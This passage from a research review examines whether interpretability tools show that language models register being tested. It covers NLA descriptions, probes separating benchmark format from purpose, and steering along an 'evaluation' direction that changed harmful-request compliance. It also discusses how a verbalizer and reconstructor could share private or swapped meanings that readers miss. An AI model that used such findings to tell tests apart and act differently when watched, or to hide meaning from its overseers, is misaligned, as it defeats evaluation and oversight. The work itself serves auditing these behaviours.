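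To show that a model uses a factor, researchers often compare an intervention with a random one of the same size. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that this control can fail to rule out an important alternative explanation. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the lead barely changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons their values from other capital questions.

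The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model depended on, not information about a particular city. A direction labelled "being tested" could pass the random control for the same reason. A better intervention would set the direction to its value in comparable real conversations. As a control, researchers could set it to its value in another equally obvious test, which should barely change the response.

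Claims about a particular response need a comparison on the same prompt. Denamganaï made such a comparison by running a model on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The hint changed the model's answer to some questions and, for others, pointed to the answer it would have given anyway. A linear probe on the model's activations could partly distinguish these two cases, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. A description can therefore omit a cause even when the activation contains information about it.

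### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, examines whether a description names a state correctly. It distinguishes the parts of a description that identify an activation from the parts that say what the activation does. In their example, a description states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would make the reconstruction worse only to the extent that the new wording changes it.

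The finding that true claims usually help reconstruction more than false ones does not answer this question, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only claims about the input text. They also found that false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the activation and true claims are, on average, the closest.

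They make a related objection to the evidence on test awareness. The NLA's descriptions mentioned tests more often on evaluations than in real conversations, and less often after researchers made the prompts more realistic. A state that encodes benchmark formatting or a general impression of artificiality would produce the same pattern. The grading examples that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published show how hard it is to distinguish awareness of a test from recognition of its format. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness because it names a benchmark of difficult science questions, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. A verbalizer could have produced either description from an exam-like format alone.

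The formatting objection is weaker against the steering experiment, because the steering vector came from matched prompts, so formatting should contribute little to it. But the vector could represent testing as a topic, which a model can do without believing that it is being tested.

The even-number experiment is similarly ambiguous. Editing "reward" to "penalty" led to more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affected the choice but object to calling it a belief. The steering vector carries the edited content, and the model may respond to it as it would to a prompt that said even numbers were penalised. The result would look the same if the state represented the instructions or a tendency to produce certain numbers.

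### SAE labels and graph nodes

SAE labels have the same weakness, because a label can predict where a feature is active even if it describes something that only accompanies the true pattern. In an exploratory analysis of Gemma 3 1B, Nayan and colleagues looked for SAE features that matched a direction separating tests from real use. No feature matched the direction closely, and most of the features whose activity differed strongly between tests and real use appeared to reflect formatting.

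Attribution graphs use these feature labels. A feature that is active on Dallas, Houston and El Paso could represent Texas or large cities in the southern United States. An edge from this feature to "Austin" does not show which label is correct, because the edge's weight is the same under either one.

Features are easier to test than NLA descriptions because their directions are fixed and don't depend on their labels. Researchers can change the features and compare the result with what the labels predict, as they did when they swapped Texas features for California ones. The features came from a transcoder, but the model under study produced the answer, "Sacramento", so the result could have contradicted the labels. A sentence in an NLA's description has no direction until the reconstructor supplies one, and that direction may depend on the rest of the description.

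The Sacramento result still doesn't show that the features represent a state in general, because they might represent only what the model needs to find a capital. Researchers could test this by making the same swap in questions about the state's governor or largest city. The objection therefore applies to all three tools, but a label on a feature is easier to test than a sentence from an NLA.

### Prompts that separate the rival readings

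The best way to answer the formatting objection is to vary a prompt's purpose independently of its format, as Devbunova (2026) did with Llama 3.1 8B in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. The benchmark prompts came from standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, and the ordinary requests were users' opening messages to a chatbot. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, and used opening lines from a dialogue test as evaluation prompts in a casual format.

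The standard approach is to train a linear probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests, but the two differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova compared such a probe with one trained on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluations.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
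| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Changing the format from casual to benchmark raised the standard probe's rate by about 97 percentage points, averaged over the two purposes. Changing the purpose from real use to evaluation raised it by only about 2 points, averaged over the two formats. For the probe trained on all four groups, the change in format raised the rate by about 3 points and the change in purpose by about 96. Rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark format, had almost no effect on the standard probe, so that probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

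The second probe may have succeeded by learning to recognise where the prompts came from. All the casual evaluation prompts came from one dataset, and the probe was tested on prompts from the same sources as its training data. It also classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as real use, which is hard to explain if it detects evaluations in general. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can appear to detect test awareness while responding almost entirely to format.

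Nayan and colleagues used the same four-group design to test whether models themselves could recognise evaluations. Across 32 model runs, the best AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but fell almost to chance, at 0.508, when format no longer indicated the answer. In a separate set of questions about whether the model was under its developer's oversight, rewording made Gemma's own answers much worse, but a probe remained almost perfect. The rewording was meant to preserve the questions' content, so the probe could still have relied on their subject matter.

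The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B along a direction separating evaluation from real use. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering towards "deployment" made it less likely. Random vectors had no such effect, so the model uses something along this direction. But telling models that a grader would assess their response made them comply less often, on average across 35 models. If the direction represented a belief about being tested, we would expect steering towards "evaluation" to reduce compliance too. The comparison is imperfect because the steering result comes from a single model, but it counts against the simplest label for the direction, "belief about being tested".

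Nobody appears to have published the four-group comparison for the Claude NLAs. The realism edits changed the format and the apparent purpose together, so to separate their effects, researchers would also need real users' questions in benchmark format and evaluations that look like casual requests.

### Several explanations can fit one behaviour

Even when interventions support an explanation, a different one may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it, including

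$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (A \land \lnot B) \lor (B \land \lnot A).$$

Both formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could reproduce its answers on their own. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly, and each had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps.

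They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each placement by copying internal values from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful placements between them. Passing an intervention test therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

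The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training the network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which does many tasks with the same components, is more constrained than a toy network. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

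Yavuz found a related problem in three pretrained models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, the models came to prefer "Simba". Such replacements changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, replacing either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to change the answer. An investigator who found only one group could easily mistake it for the only place where the model stores the intermediate step.

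Separate groups were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. The neurons did more than carry the main character's name. Values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

Researchers disagree about how much non-uniqueness matters. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable and to describe real causes and entities in the network. On this view, two incompatible explanations can't both be right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more pragmatic and treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network. On its view, researchers should state which questions an explanation is meant to answer and measure how often it answers them correctly.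 Two explanations can then be equally good for one purpose, while one is better for another.

The pragmatic view works best when rival explanations make the same predictions, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that their predictions can differ. It varied seven defensible choices of analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An investigator who reported only one of these circuits would hide a disagreement about how the model works.

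*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of the problem. The first is that many dictionaries or probes can fit the same activations, as when SAEs trained from different random starts learn different features. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. The second is that a network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour, so removing one may change nothing because another takes over. This calls for more targeted interventions, including removing several candidates together.

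### Words that mean something else to the reconstructor

An NLA's description can also mislead if the verbalizer and reconstructor use words differently from the reader. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "real user" whenever it would otherwise have written "evaluation", and the reverse, and the reconstructor switched the terms back. The rebuilt activation would be identical, but a reader would draw the opposite conclusion about the model. Denamganaï proves that this holds for any consistent and reversible change of wording. If σ makes the change and σ⁻¹ undoes it, then

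$$(\text{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \text{AV}) = \text{AR} \circ \text{AV}.$$

The reconstruction score depends only on the combined result of the two models, so it can't detect the change. Researchers who study how artificial agents develop languages know this problem well, because agents that train only with each other often settle on signals that outsiders misunderstand.

The proof covers only the reconstruction score. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its earlier way of writing, which discourages a switch of meanings but doesn't ensure that the earlier descriptions are true.

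Paraphrasing or translating a description can reveal a code that depends on exact wording or word order. It may not reveal a code in which phrases have switched meanings, because the reconstructor could correct the French for "real user" in the same way as the English. A more direct test is to give the descriptions to a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer. For the Qwen NLA, a reconstructor from another model's NLA was no worse than the original at using the descriptions to choose true accounts of a conversation. For the Gemma NLA, the outside reconstructor did worse when the accounts kept their original wording, which suggests that the verbalizer and its own reconstructor share some private conventions.

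In Denamganaï's tests, automated readers could often use an NLA's description to tell which conversation it came from, but they were much worse at choosing between a true account of that conversation and versions with one or two claims changed. A reader with the transcript almost always chose correctly. Both NLAs had this problem, which is their main weakness, and the conventions above do not explain it. Nothing in NLA training requires a description to rule out a similar but false account.

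### Predicting what happens next

An explanation should predict how responses change on new prompts and under new interventions. Researchers need to write down these predictions before they see the results, because almost any description can seem to fit afterwards. For the state labelled "the model believes it is being tested", three readings make different predictions about when it should be active:

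| New prompt | Belief about being tested | Benchmark formatting | Artificial situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real user's question, set out as multiple choice | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A casual message with convincing evidence that it belongs to an evaluation | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A user's request to continue an obviously invented story | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

If the state passes these checks, interventions can show whether the model uses it as the label implies. Adding the state should affect responses much as convincing the model that it is being tested does, and should have little effect where convincing it has none. Setting the state to its value in real conversations should reverse the effect, even in kinds of test that weren't used to find the state.

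Šekrst and Geld suggest a check for NLAs that takes fewer resources. Researchers edit the part of a description that says what a state does, then see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the response changes as expected under the claim. Šekrst and Geld also recommend reporting untested claims about what a state does separately from the parts of the description that identify the state.

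In this check, the steering vector may simply introduce the edited idea, a weakness Hu and Greenblatt identify in the even-number experiment. The check therefore needs controls, such as the vectors from unrelated edits that they used. The prediction should also be about something the edited words do not mention. If the edit changes "test" to "real conversation", a change in how the model treats a confidential file is more informative than the model writing "this is a real conversation".

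Part of the explanation of line breaking met this standard by correctly predicting that inserting "@@" would disrupt a line break. The label "being tested" has not yet passed a comparable test in the Claude models. For now, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the models' activations contain something that varies with the signs of a test, and that removing concepts related to artificial situations can change what Sonnet 4.5 does.
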